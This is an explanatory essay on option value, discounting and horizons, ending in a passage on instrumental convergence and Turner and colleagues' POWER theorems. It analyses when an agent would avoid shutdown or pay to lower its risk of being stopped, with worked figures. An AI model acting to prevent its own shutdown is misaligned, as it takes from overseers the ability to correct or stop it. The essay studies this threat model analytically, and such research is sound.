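# When Short Horizons and Steep Discounting Make Keeping Options Open a Losing Investment

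## What does it cost to keep an option open, and what does it return?

An option is a course of action that an agent can still take later but need not take. Suppose a railway sells a fixed ticket for £100 and a flexible one for £120, and refunds £100 of the flexible fare if the passenger cancels before the day of travel. The extra £20 buys the option of staying at home. It is a *holding cost*, which is whatever an agent gives up to keep an option available. Some holding costs fall due once, as this one does, while others recur at every step, like the rent on a storage unit for furniture the owner might want again.

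Whether £20 is a good price depends on how likely the trip is to fall through. Suppose the traveller is going to a meeting that is worth £300 to her if it takes place and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a 30% chance that the organisers will cancel it. With the fixed £100 ticket, her expected net benefit is 0.7 × £300 − £100 = £110. If she could decide after learning whether the meeting will happen, she would spend the £100 only in the 70% of cases where it does, and her expected net benefit would be 0.7 × £200 = £140. The £30 difference is the *option value*, which is how much better an agent expects to do by choosing later than by committing now. It is more than the £20 holding cost, so the flexible ticket is worth buying. If the chance of cancellation were 10%, the option value would be only £10 and the flexible ticket would not be worth the extra £20.

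The timing of payments and returns also matters. The traveller pays her £20 on the day she books, and any refund comes weeks later. Other outlays are recovered gradually. The time it takes for the gains to equal the outlay is called the *payback period*. A discount card that costs £60 and saves its holder £10 a month has a payback period of six months. This measure counts a pound next year as equal to a pound today, but many agents value the later pound less. An agent that gives little weight to the future can lose by buying an option that a patient agent should buy.

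### Learning before an irreversible step

The traveller's £30 comes entirely from hearing about the meeting before she has to choose. If the organisers cancelled only after her train had left, the right to a refund would be worth nothing to her. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of the information that an agent gains by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who all published in 1974.

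The OECD's example is a forest that its owner can preserve or irreversibly clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but the value of the forest is not, because it may or may not hold very useful genetic information. In made-up figures, cleared land yields 50 in the present period and 80 in the next, while the standing forest yields 30 now and then either 140 or 20 with even odds. Clearing at once is worth 130 and preserving for good is worth 110 on average, so an analyst who compares only these two would choose to clear. But the owner can also wait one period, learn what the forest is worth, and then keep it if it yields 140 or clear it for 80 if it doesn't. That plan is worth 30 + 110 = 140 on average, more than either alternative. Compared with clearing at once, waiting costs 20 in the first period and learning adds an average of 30 in the second, the same figures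 as in the ticket example.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the gain from learning as

E[max{·}] − max{E[·]}

that is, the average result of choosing best once the facts are in, less the result of choosing best on averages alone. For the forest's second period this is 110 − 80. The gain is never negative, because someone who has learned the facts can still make the choice that she would have made without them. It can be zero, though. It is zero if waiting teaches the agent nothing, and also if nothing that it could learn would change its choice.

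(Confusingly, environmental economists also use "option value" for a quantity that depends on risk aversion and can be negative. The gain from learning needs no risk aversion: every sum above is a plain average.)

Business economists use a related idea, the *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business decision such as investing, waiting or abandoning. Fisher argued that the value Dixit and Pindyck gave to postponing an investment in their 1994 book is formally the same as the quasi-option value in the forest problem. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that the owner preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving when learning is possible. In the forest above, these values are 30 and 10. They differ by the holding cost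 of 20, so they would be equal if waiting were free.

The owner bears the holding cost in the present, but the gain from learning comes in the future, so impatience reduces the value of the gain and not the cost. Halving the weight of the second period lowers the gain from learning to 15, which is less than the holding cost of 20. The owner should then clear the forest, even though the uncertainty and the irreversibility have not changed.

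There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD cites an estimate by Bulte and colleagues (2002) for tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified more conservation there, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and estimated the compensation they would need to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more. It was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on because the survey had only 158 respondents and asked a hypothetical question.

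It is also not always obvious which choice keeps options open. A government that postpones emissions cuts keeps its money uncommitted but lets warming accumulate, and the OECD treats both the spending and the warming as irreversible.

### How much the future counts

Models of impatience usually multiply a reward by a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A reward one step away gets γ times the weight of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away gets γ² times the weight. Economists more often quote a *discount rate* r, a percentage per year or per step, with γ = 1/(1 + r), so a high rate means a low factor. Readers of the AI literature have to watch for this difference because *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), a much-discussed paper on why artificial agents might keep their options open, calls γ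 itself the "discount rate".

A *horizon* is the number of steps after which an agent counts nothing. Someone with a horizon of four months should not buy the discount card that takes six months to pay for itself. Discounting has no such cutoff, but the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and this sum serves as an *effective horizon*, a rough measure of how many steps matter to a discounting agent. At γ = 0.9 the sum is 10, yet the first ten steps carry only about 65% of the total weight.

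| Discount factor γ | Discount rate r per step | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward ten steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 steps | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 10 steps | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 steps | 0.90 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. An effective horizon of 100 steps is under two minutes if a step lasts a second, and a century if a step lasts a year. An agent's effective horizon also differs from its *search depth*, the number of steps ahead that it can compute. A chess program may be scored only on the final result and still be able to search just a dozen moves ahead.

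### Whose uncertainty?

Researchers who study artificial agents usually model this as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities that an action will lead to one state or another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an *optimal policy* earns the highest possible discounted reward for a given reward function. Reinforcement learning finds good policies by trial and error. Turner and colleagues point out that optimal policies are greedy at γ = 0, meaning the agent goes to whichever next state has the highest reward, regardless of where it can go from there.

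If an agent knows its reward function and its environment, and nothing happens by chance, it knows its best path before it takes the first step. It has nothing left to find out, so it lacks the traveller's reason for buying flexibility and needs only that one path.

Yet people who write about such agents often say that most of them would keep their options open. This is true in one sense, but the uncertainty is that of an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, illustrates this with a small game. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Suppose there are five prizes, there is no penalty for waiting, and the observer has no idea which prize the agent likes best. The agent takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all four others, so the observer should put the chance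 that it waits at 80%.

If the agent wants the third prize, though, it waits twice and takes it. It would give up nothing to keep the fourth and fifth prizes available, because they are no use to it. An agent's own uncertainty gives it a reason to give something up for options, but an observer's uncertainty about the agent does not.

Turner and colleagues take the view of an observer who may not know the agent's reward function. Their measure of a state, POWER, is roughly how well an agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. They reasonably point out that a developer may deploy a system without knowing the exact form of its reward, and that anyone thinking about future systems has to do without the details. Their theorems also cover the case where the observer does know the reward function, since they count the ways of shuffling rewards among the states and find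 that at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the side with more options as favour the other side.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to that last step because an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. He imagines an agent for which being shut down is worth 3 and every other state is worth 2 or less. This agent will shut itself down, no matter how many reshufflings of those numbers would make staying on the better choice.

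Thorstad is right about the single agent. A forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's goal can still use the count, as long as all goals look equally likely to him. But it is a mistake to conclude from the forecast that the agent values having options, because we know only that many possible goals lie along the path with more branches.

### Instrumental convergence, and the time it takes

The best-known claim made from an observer's point of view is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that attaining some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) concludes that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Much of this amounts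 to keeping options open, because an agent that no longer runs can do nothing later, and spare resources can serve plans the agent has yet to make.

An agent won't necessarily pursue something that would help it. Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis accordingly into Goal Realization (certain things would help with most goals) and Goal Pursuit (agents are likely to pursue those things). Gallow draws the same distinction. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. In another of his examples, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind or hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk.

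Bostrom accounts for this in his argument for self-preservation, which starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". In a footnote he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, and he grants that agents without easy ways of gathering resources may often find the investment not worth making. The thesis therefore depends on the agent's horizon, though people seldom mention this when they repeat it. If a resource takes ten steps to acquire and the agent counts only rewards within the next five, the agent has no reason to start, however much the resource would have helped its goal at step twenty.

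An investment is no worse for an agent that discounts the future merely because it is made late. In another footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that discounts exponentially and spreads through space by sending out probes. The speed of light limits how fast its resources can grow, so the resources it will gain in the far future are worth almost nothing to it today. Bostrom points out that the resources spent launching a probe 100 million years from now are also worth almost nothing today, and that the same discount factor shrinks both the outlay and the gain. The low present value of late gains is therefore not a reason for the agent to plan to stop expanding. For an impatient agent, the delay between the outlay and the return counts against an investment, whether it is made early or late.

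## How far ahead must an agent care before an option pays for itself?

By waiting, the forest owner lost 20 in the first period and gained an average of 30 in the second from what she learned. If she discounts the second period by a factor γ, she should wait when 30γ is more than 20, which means γ must be above two-thirds. This threshold is the *break-even discount factor*, the γ at which the gain from keeping an option open equals the loss. The figures in the examples below are made up, and the thresholds follow from them by arithmetic.

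### One payment and one payoff

Suppose an agent pays c now to keep an option open and expects to gain B from it after k steps. It should keep the option if

γ^k · B > c

Dividing by B and taking the k-th root gives the break-even discount factor:

γ* = (c/B)^(1/k)

If keeping an option has a cost of 1 now and brings a gain of 2 one step later, the agent needs a discount factor γ above 0.5 for the option to be worth keeping. The threshold rises to 0.933 if the gain comes after ten steps and 0.993 if it comes after a hundred. These thresholds correspond to discount rates of 100%, 7.2% and 0.7% per step. Investors call this break-even rate the internal rate of return. If the gain is smaller than the cost, the option isn't worth keeping, however patient the agent is.

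As with Bostrom's probes, the starting date makes no difference. If the agent gives up reward at step 1,000 and receives the benefit at step 1,010, both are multiplied by an extra γ^1000, which cancels when they are compared.

B has to be the difference between what the agent gets with the option and what it would have got without it. This is easy to work out for a refundable ticket but harder for a firm deciding when to build a factory, because impatience lowers the value of both the factory and waiting.

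### Payments and gains in instalments

Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of reward now to gain 0.1 at every later step, forever. Without discounting, the payback period is ten steps. With a discount factor of γ, the gains are worth 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ³ + … = 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. If the agent instead gives up c to gain g per step, γ must be above c/(c + g) for the discounted gains to exceed the loss.

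At γ = 10/11 the effective horizon is 11 steps, one more than the payback period. This one-step difference is the same whatever the cost and the gain, because the effective horizon also includes the present step. So for a gain that never ends, an agent can compare its effective horizon with the payback period.

The comparison fails if the gains eventually stop. If the gains of 0.1 stop after twenty steps, the payback period is still ten steps, but the agent now needs a γ above about 0.928. If they stop after ten steps, only an agent that doesn't discount breaks even. The payback period also understates how long a discounting agent takes to break even. With permanent gains of 0.1, an agent with γ = 0.95 needs 15 steps to recover its initial 1, and an agent with γ = 0.92 needs 25.

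Now suppose the gain comes all at once and the cost is spread out. The agent pays 0.1 at each of ten steps, starting now, and then receives 2. The total cost is 1 and the payoff is ten steps away, as in one of the cases above, where the threshold was 0.933. Here the threshold is about 0.89, because the agent also discounts the nine instalments that lie in the future. An agent that starts will also finish, because the threshold for continuing falls as the payoff gets closer and fewer instalments remain. After five instalments, it is about 0.66.

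The threshold falls much further if the payoff can come at any time. Suppose the agent still pays 0.1 per step, but each following step has a 10% chance of bringing the opportunity, which pays 2 and ends the payments. The average wait is still ten steps and the average total bill is still 1. But each payment now gives the agent a 10% chance of receiving 2 one step later, which is worth 0.2γ, so the agent should keep paying as long as γ is above 0.5. If the opportunity doesn't come up, the agent faces the same choice again. Someone who might need her stored furniture any month can therefore justify the rent with much less patience than someone who knows she will need it in exactly ten months.

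### How much longer will an agent wait for a bigger prize?

Solving the first formula for the delay instead of the discount factor gives the longest wait that an agent should accept:

k < ln(B/c) / ln(1/γ)

Under discounting, the longest wait worth accepting grows only with the logarithm of the payoff. The table gives this limit in steps for three discount factors and, for contrast, for an agent that has a ten-step horizon and doesn't discount within it.

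| Payoff divided by cost | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Horizon of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 69 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 687 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 131.1 | 1,375 | 10 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent should wait up to six steps for a prize worth twice its outlay. It should wait up to 65 steps for a prize worth a thousand times its outlay, and up to 131 for one worth a million times. Each thousandfold increase in the prize adds about 66 steps.

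An agent with a fixed horizon ignores any reward beyond it, however large. If it counts everything within ten steps equally and nothing afterwards, it will give up 1 unit of reward now for 1.01 units at step ten, but not for a million at step eleven. An agent with γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of the same length, but it needs at least 2.87 units at step ten and 3.19 at step eleven, so it would accept the million.

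*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share ε of the total weight, which is stricter than the usual 1/(1 − γ). Under exponential (or geometric) discounting, this number is log_γ ε, rounded up, the same logarithm as in the formula above with ε in place of c/B. At γ = 0.9, all but 1% of the weight lies within 44 steps, more than four times the usual figure of 10. Even so, the horizon is finite for any γ below 1, and *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

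A hard cutoff can also make an agent hold an option for too long. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, distinguish a fixed lifetime, which ends on a set date, from a constant horizon, which moves forward with the agent. They describe an agent that can either wait or cash in at each step, where cashing in pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, rising towards 1 but never reaching it. Suppose the agent has a constant horizon that covers only the present step and the next. At the first step it waits, planning to take 2/3 at the second. At the second step it can see 3/4 one step ahead, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting in this way forever and earns nothing.

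An exponential discounter in the same position eventually takes the prize. With γ = 0.9, it waits two steps and takes 3/4, because a third wait would lose more to discounting than it would add to the prize. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they too have a constant horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble in practice, presumably because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

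### The chance of being stopped

Impatience is one reason to discount future rewards. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives two others. A discount factor can represent an unknown ending time, and it can make learning more stable by reducing errors and noise from distant rewards. An unknown ending time changes what an agent should do, while more stable learning is an engineering convenience.

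Suppose that at each step the agent has a chance h of being stopped for good. It survives k steps with probability (1 − h)^k, so even if it is perfectly patient, a payoff of B after k steps is worth only (1 − h)^k · B on average. This is the first formula with 1 − h in place of γ. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) show in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that every policy has the same value in a Markov decision process with this risk of stopping as in one with the corresponding discounting.

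If the agent is also impatient, the two factors multiply to γ(1 − h). An agent with γ = 0.999 and no risk of being stopped should wait up to 693 steps to double its outlay. With a 10% chance of being stopped at each step, its combined factor falls to about 0.899 and its limit to six and a half steps. A patient agent that is likely to be stopped therefore behaves like an impatient agent that is safe, and an observer who sees only which delayed payoffs they pursue can't tell them apart.

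The danger may also threaten only the payoff. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of an animal whose food store a rival may raid and a lender whose debtor may default. If the chance of loss is constant, the animal and the lender should discount the stored food or the loan exponentially, but this risk gives them no reason to discount anything else.

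All this assumes that the agent cannot change h. If it can, reducing h becomes another possible investment, and one that is worth more to a patient agent than to an impatient one. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 receives 1 at every step from the next one on, for as long as it keeps running, and faces a 10% chance per step of being stopped. Its combined factor is 0.891 and its future is worth 8.2. Halving the risk to 5% would raise that value to 15.8, so the agent should give up as much as 7.6 in immediate reward for the protection. An agent with γ = 0.5 facing the same risk should give up no more than 0.09. An agent with γ = 0.891 and no risk of being stopped makes the same choices as the first agent when h is fixed, but it should give up nothing for protection.

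Investing in safety also changes which other investments are worthwhile. Halving the danger raises the longest wait the first agent should accept to double an outlay from 6 steps to 11. Greater safety may lead an agent to accept distant payoffs it had turned down because of danger, but it won't change the decision of an agent that is already safe and turns them down out of impatience.

How much an agent should spend on lowering one danger depends on the dangers it can't lower. Nettle (2010), in *Why Are There Social Gradients in Preventative Health Behavior?*, gives the analogy of a car owner who wouldn't spend much on repairs in a place where thieves often steal cars. If the agent above also faced an unavoidable 30% chance per step of being stopped by something else, halving the 10% danger would be worth only about 0.27, down from 7.6.

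Nettle used this reasoning to ask why poorer people in rich countries take less care of their health on average, even where doing so costs no money. In his model, a person divides time and energy between looking after her health and everything else she needs to do. The first lowers some risks of death but not others, such as those from polluted air. As the unavoidable risk rises, the optimal effort to spend on her health falls, so her total risk rises by more than the increase in unavoidable risk. The effect is strongest when unavoidable risk is low. An increase from 0.5% to 1% a year changes the best choice much more than an increase from 4.5% to 5%.

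The evidence that people behave this way is suggestive. Brown and Pepper (2024), in *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis*, review surveys in which people who think they are likely to die of something beyond their control report less effort to stay healthy. They also describe three experiments by Pepper and Nettle, who gave participants made-up projections of their life expectancy and told them whether their own behaviour was responsible. This influenced whether participants chose a healthy or an unhealthy food as a reward. However, the surveys rely on self-reports, and choosing a snack is very different from looking after one's health over a lifetime. Brown and Pepper know of no other experiments that test the idea directly.

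### Unknown danger and changes of mind

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that the shape of an agent's discounting changes when it doesn't know how dangerous its position is. A risk-neutral agent should discount exponentially if the danger is constant and known, but if the danger is constant and unknown, it has to average over the possibilities. An agent in a high-danger world probably won't survive the first few steps, so one that is still running after a hundred steps is probably in a safer world. Its chance of survival therefore falls steeply at first and more gently later. For one spread of beliefs about the danger, the weight of a reward t steps away is exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average danger. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, and the systematic review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* finds that curves of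 this shape consistently fit people's choices between delayed rewards very well.

A hyperbolic discounter can change its mind about an option merely because time has passed. For example, an agent might weight a payoff t steps away by 1/(1 + t) and consider an option that costs 1 and returns 2.5 five steps after the payment. Ten steps before the payment, the agent values the cost at 1/11, or 0.09, and the return at 2.5/16, or 0.16, so it plans to pay. When the payment falls due, the cost counts in full and the return is worth 2.5/6, or 0.42, so the agent refuses. It changes its mind when the payment is two steps away.

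An exponential discounter can't do this, because the common factor cancels. It either wants the option at every distance, if its γ is above 0.83, or never wants it. Lattimore and Hutter extend a theorem that the economist Strotz published in 1955. They prove that an agent that applies the same discount curve afresh at each moment is certain to stick to its plans in every environment only if the curve is exponential.

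The words "afresh at each new moment" matter because a hyperbolic discounter whose weights come from uncertainty about danger has no reason to reverse its choice. If it has survived ten steps, it has learned that its position is probably safer than it feared. Its weight for a reward j steps further on is now 11/(11 + j), so the return of 2.5 is worth 1.72 when the payment falls due, and the agent pays as planned. It reverses its choice only if it ignores what it learned from surviving earlier steps, or if every new offer comes with a new unknown danger.

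Fedus and colleagues give an example of the second kind. A stranger offers you $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people would take the million today because they doubt he will return. If he offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would choose the larger sum, since someone who keeps his word for a year will probably keep it for another day.

Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always lead to a reversal either. In the example above, the agent plans to pay when the payment is ten steps away but declines when it is due only if the return lies between about 1.45 and 6. With a smaller return it never plans to pay, and with a larger one it pays as planned. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested simulated agents that could take a small reward at once or work towards a larger, later one. The exponential discounters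 always kept to their plans. The hyperbolic ones did too, except at one of the settings tested, where the agent put off the work for ever.

An agent that foresees its own change of mind may do better with fewer options. Ten steps before the payment, the agent above values its plan at 0.16 − 0.09, or about 0.07. If it expects to back out, it should be willing to pay up to that amount to make that impossible. Lattimore and Hutter also mention that an agent that knows it will soon become short-sighted may gain by paying to commit itself in advance.

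### How long is a step?

The thresholds above also depend on how long a step lasts. If an option takes one day to return twice what an agent puts in, an agent that acts once a day needs a γ above 0.5 for the option to be worthwhile. The threshold rises to 0.972 for an agent that acts every hour and 0.999992 for one that acts every second. These thresholds all represent the same degree of patience in calendar time.

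Designers of artificial agents can therefore make an agent more short-sighted by making it faster. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, point this out for robots and simulations, where the length of a step is often arbitrary. An agent with γ = 0.99 that acts ten times a second has an effective horizon of ten seconds. If it acts fifty times a second with the same γ, the horizon shrinks to two seconds. To prevent this, Tallec and colleagues raise γ to the power of the step length, which here means using about 0.998 for the faster agent. They also scale the rewards by the step length, as one would have to do with a holding cost such as rent. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, applies the same correction for agents that choose actions less often, changing the discount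 factor from γ to γ^n when an agent repeats each action n times before choosing again.

However, the risk of being stopped usually depends on how much time passes rather than how many actions the agent takes. A 10% chance per day of being stopped is about one in a million per second, so an agent that acts every second can do far more than a slow one before something stops it, but it has no more reason to neglect tomorrow.

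An agent with a discount factor very close to 1 may still be fairly short-sighted. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2. It chose an action every 0.133 seconds, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. At one stage, Berner and colleagues trained it with γ = 0.9993, an effective horizon of about three minutes. With that discount factor, waiting for an investment to double is worthwhile only if it takes less than about two minutes. When they resumed training the already skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, with diminishing returns up to the longest horizons they tried, between six and twelve minutes. The short horizon had evidently hurt its play, though the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from keeping options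 open or from other long-term play.

For an agent built on a language model, a step can mean either one token (a word or part of a word) or one turn (a whole reply followed by a response from the environment). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train such agents on household tasks, online shopping and puzzles with a separate discount factor for each. They use 0.95 per turn to judge how much each reply contributed to later success, and 1 per token, which means no discounting, to compare the choices made within a reply. The discount per turn gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, however long the replies are. If they had applied 0.95 to every token instead, a reward at the end of a 200-token reply would have had a weight of about 0.00004 at its first token.

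## Which goals favour the flexible choice when a reinforcement learning agent discounts steeply?

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, its next step takes it to a final state, where it stays for good. If it goes right, it first passes through k states that pay nothing, and then it can settle in any one of n final states. Each final state pays a fixed reward at every step the agent spends there. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal treats these rewards as independent and as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. (The fork is a made-up illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers discussed below.)

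Going right keeps n options open, and the holding cost is the reward that the agent could have collected on the left in the meantime. Let x be the reward of the left-hand state and M the highest reward on the right. Over the agent's whole future, going left is worth x·γ/(1 − γ). The best state on the right pays M in the same way but starts k steps later, so its value has an extra factor of γ^k. The agent should therefore go right if

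γ^k · M > x

The observer can turn this into a share of goals. Because x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below 0.3 is 0.3, and the chance that it is below γ^k·M is γ^k·M. M varies from goal to goal, but the highest of n such rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. Going right is therefore optimal for a share

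γ^k · n/(n + 1)

of reward functions. With one step of delay and two final states on the right, this is a majority only if γ is above 0.75. With ten final states the threshold falls to 0.55, and it never quite reaches 0.5, however many states there are. In general, if γ^k is 1/2 or less, no number of options makes going right the best choice for most goals. At γ = 0.9 and a delay of six steps, it takes sixteen final states to get a bare majority. At seven steps a million wouldn't be enough, and at γ = 0.5 even one step of delay is too much.

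A single final state gives an average reward of 1/2, and the best of many can give at most 1, so extra options can at most double the agent's expected reward. An agent with γ = 0.9 should therefore wait no more than six steps for that reward, the same limit that applies to doubling an outlay.

An agent that doesn't discount but counts only the next H steps collects x for H steps on the left, or M for H − k steps on the right. As long as k is no more than H, the share of goals for which it should go right is

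(1 − k/H) · n/(n + 1)

With two final states on the right, most goals favour going right only if the delay is less than a quarter of the horizon. However many final states there are on the right, the delay must be less than half the horizon. For a one-step delay, the hard cutoff gives the same result as the discounted formula if H equals the effective horizon. For longer delays, the cutoff reduces the share more. A five-step delay multiplies the share by 0.5 for an agent with a ten-step horizon, but by 0.59 for one with γ = 0.9.

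The horizon formula also depends on the final states giving reward at every step. If each gave its reward only once, on arrival, the agent with a hard cutoff would be indifferent to any delay that ended within its horizon. The formula for the discounting agent would stay the same.

### One target, or rewards along the way

The impatient agent goes left because there is something to be had there at once. Not every goal is like that. Suppose the agent wants only one thing, so that one final state pays 1 and every other state pays 0, and each final state is equally likely to be the one it wants. If the target is on the right, the left has nothing to offer, and the agent should go right however steeply it discounts, as long as γ is above 0. This happens for n/(n + 1) of such goals, and the length of the delay makes no difference. Keeping the options on the right open costs the agent nothing,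 since it has nothing better to do. (Any toll on the journey would make the discount factor matter again.)

Now suppose that the states on the way also pay rewards, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent then loses nothing on average by passing through them, and the share of goals that favour going right becomes

(1 − γ^k)/2 + γ^k · n/(n + 1)

The first term comes from the intermediate states and the second from the final states. With two or more final states on the right, the sum is above one half for every γ above 0. Steeper discounting lowers the sum towards one half but never below it.

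The table shows the share of goals for which going right is optimal if the delay is five steps and there are ten final states on the right.

| What the agent's goal rewards | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All final states, to varying degrees | 3% | 54% | 86% |
| All states, including those on the way | 51% | 74% | 89% |
| A single final state | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Whether most goals favour flexibility at a steep discount depends on how the rewards in those goals are distributed. With γ = 0.5, the same agent in the same place goes right for 3% of goals under one assumption about that distribution and for 91% under another.

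### How POWER changes with the discount factor

The best-known mathematical results on this question count goals in a similar way. They come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, and from later versions of the same paper, which they renamed *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

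V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from s, R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into an average per future step, so an agent that is sure to receive a reward of 1 at every later step has a POWER of 1 whatever its discount factor.

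If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state with only one possible future has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can go to either of two final states has a POWER of 2/3. These are the same averages as in the fork.

A choice adds less to an agent's POWER the further ahead it lies. Turner and colleagues prove that, for uniform rewards, an agent that must take ℓ steps without a choice before reaching a state with POWER P has a present POWER of (1 − γ^ℓ)/2 + γ^ℓ·P. A state one step away from ten final states has a POWER of 0.91. Ten steps earlier, with no choices in between, the agent's POWER is 0.87 at γ = 0.99, 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5004 at γ = 0.5, barely above the 0.5 it would have with no choice ahead.

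In one of their own examples, the agent can choose among three final states from one state, but only after waiting a step, while from another it can choose between two immediately. The first state has more POWER only if the discount factor γ is above 2/3. With a lower γ, the agent has more control over the part of the future it cares about if it takes the smaller, immediate choice.

### When patience can change the best move

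Turner and colleagues' April 2020 version assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. They say they couldn't prove much of interest without this assumption, because a suitably tailored distribution can make most goals favour any given part of an environment. The original fork is tailored in this sense, since the states on the way always give zero reward.

The discount factor can affect the best policy only where an agent can delay gratification. Roughly, one move must give access to a state at the second step that another move doesn't, and the agent must not have been able to do just as well by taking the greedy choice at once. An agent that can jump from any state to any other and stay there should go straight to the best one, however patient it is.

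For any single goal, the best policy changes only a finite number of times as γ rises, a result that goes back to David Blackwell in 1962. Turner and colleagues show that in an environment with N states, two given paths can overtake each other at most 2N − 2 times. But no γ below 1 is high enough for every goal. If one final state gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.995 a step sooner, an agent with γ = 0.99 chooses the nearer one. Whether an agent counts as farsighted therefore depends partly on how close the alternatives are in reward.

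They say that instrumental convergence exists where one action is optimal for more reward functions than another action from the same state. They prove that it exists, at a given state or a later one, exactly when some path from that state has a probability of being optimal that changes with the discount factor γ. So in an environment where γ never changes these probabilities, no action is optimal for more reward functions than any other from the same state.

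The fork with rewards along the way satisfies their assumption and illustrates the theorem. With one step of delay and two final states, the share of goals that favour going right is 1/2 + γ/6. This share rises from one half when the agent is completely impatient to two-thirds when it is almost perfectly patient. At γ = 0, no environment of this kind has instrumental convergence, because optimal policies are greedy and each next state is equally likely to give the highest reward.

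At the other extreme, Turner and colleagues let γ approach 1 in a small grid world from Russell and Norvig's textbook, where one square represents shutdown. The optimal policy avoids that square for 10/11 of reward functions, because the agent could stay for good in any of eleven places, each is equally likely to be the best, and only one is shutdown. If the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent it, prevention is optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions, "no matter how complex the preventative action".

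That last claim is true only in the limit as γ approaches 1, where the delay caused by prevention doesn't matter. Suppose prevention takes ten steps that give no reward, after which the agent can settle in any of the ten other places. This is the same as the earlier fork, with shutdown on the left. Prevention is then optimal for 82% of goals at γ = 0.99, 32% at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.1% at γ = 0.5. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their formal results at this stage covered only the two limits, γ near 0 and γ near 1.

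They worry about the burden of proof, though they don't expect anyone to build agents with random goals. If most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown, a designer needs a specific reason to believe that the goal she has chosen doesn't. A short horizon could be such a reason, but the table above shows that she would also have to know what the goal rewards in the meantime. If shutdown gives no reward and the goal rewards something the agent can only get by staying on, the agent will take the ten steps even at γ = 0.5.

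### Why a delay breaks the general theorem

The 2021 version's theorem that counts shuffled rewards holds at every discount factor. It compares two moves that lead into separate parts of an environment, each of which the agent can enter only by that move. It applies only if the larger part contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the states can be relabelled so that every path in the smaller part is also a path in the larger part, with the same timing.

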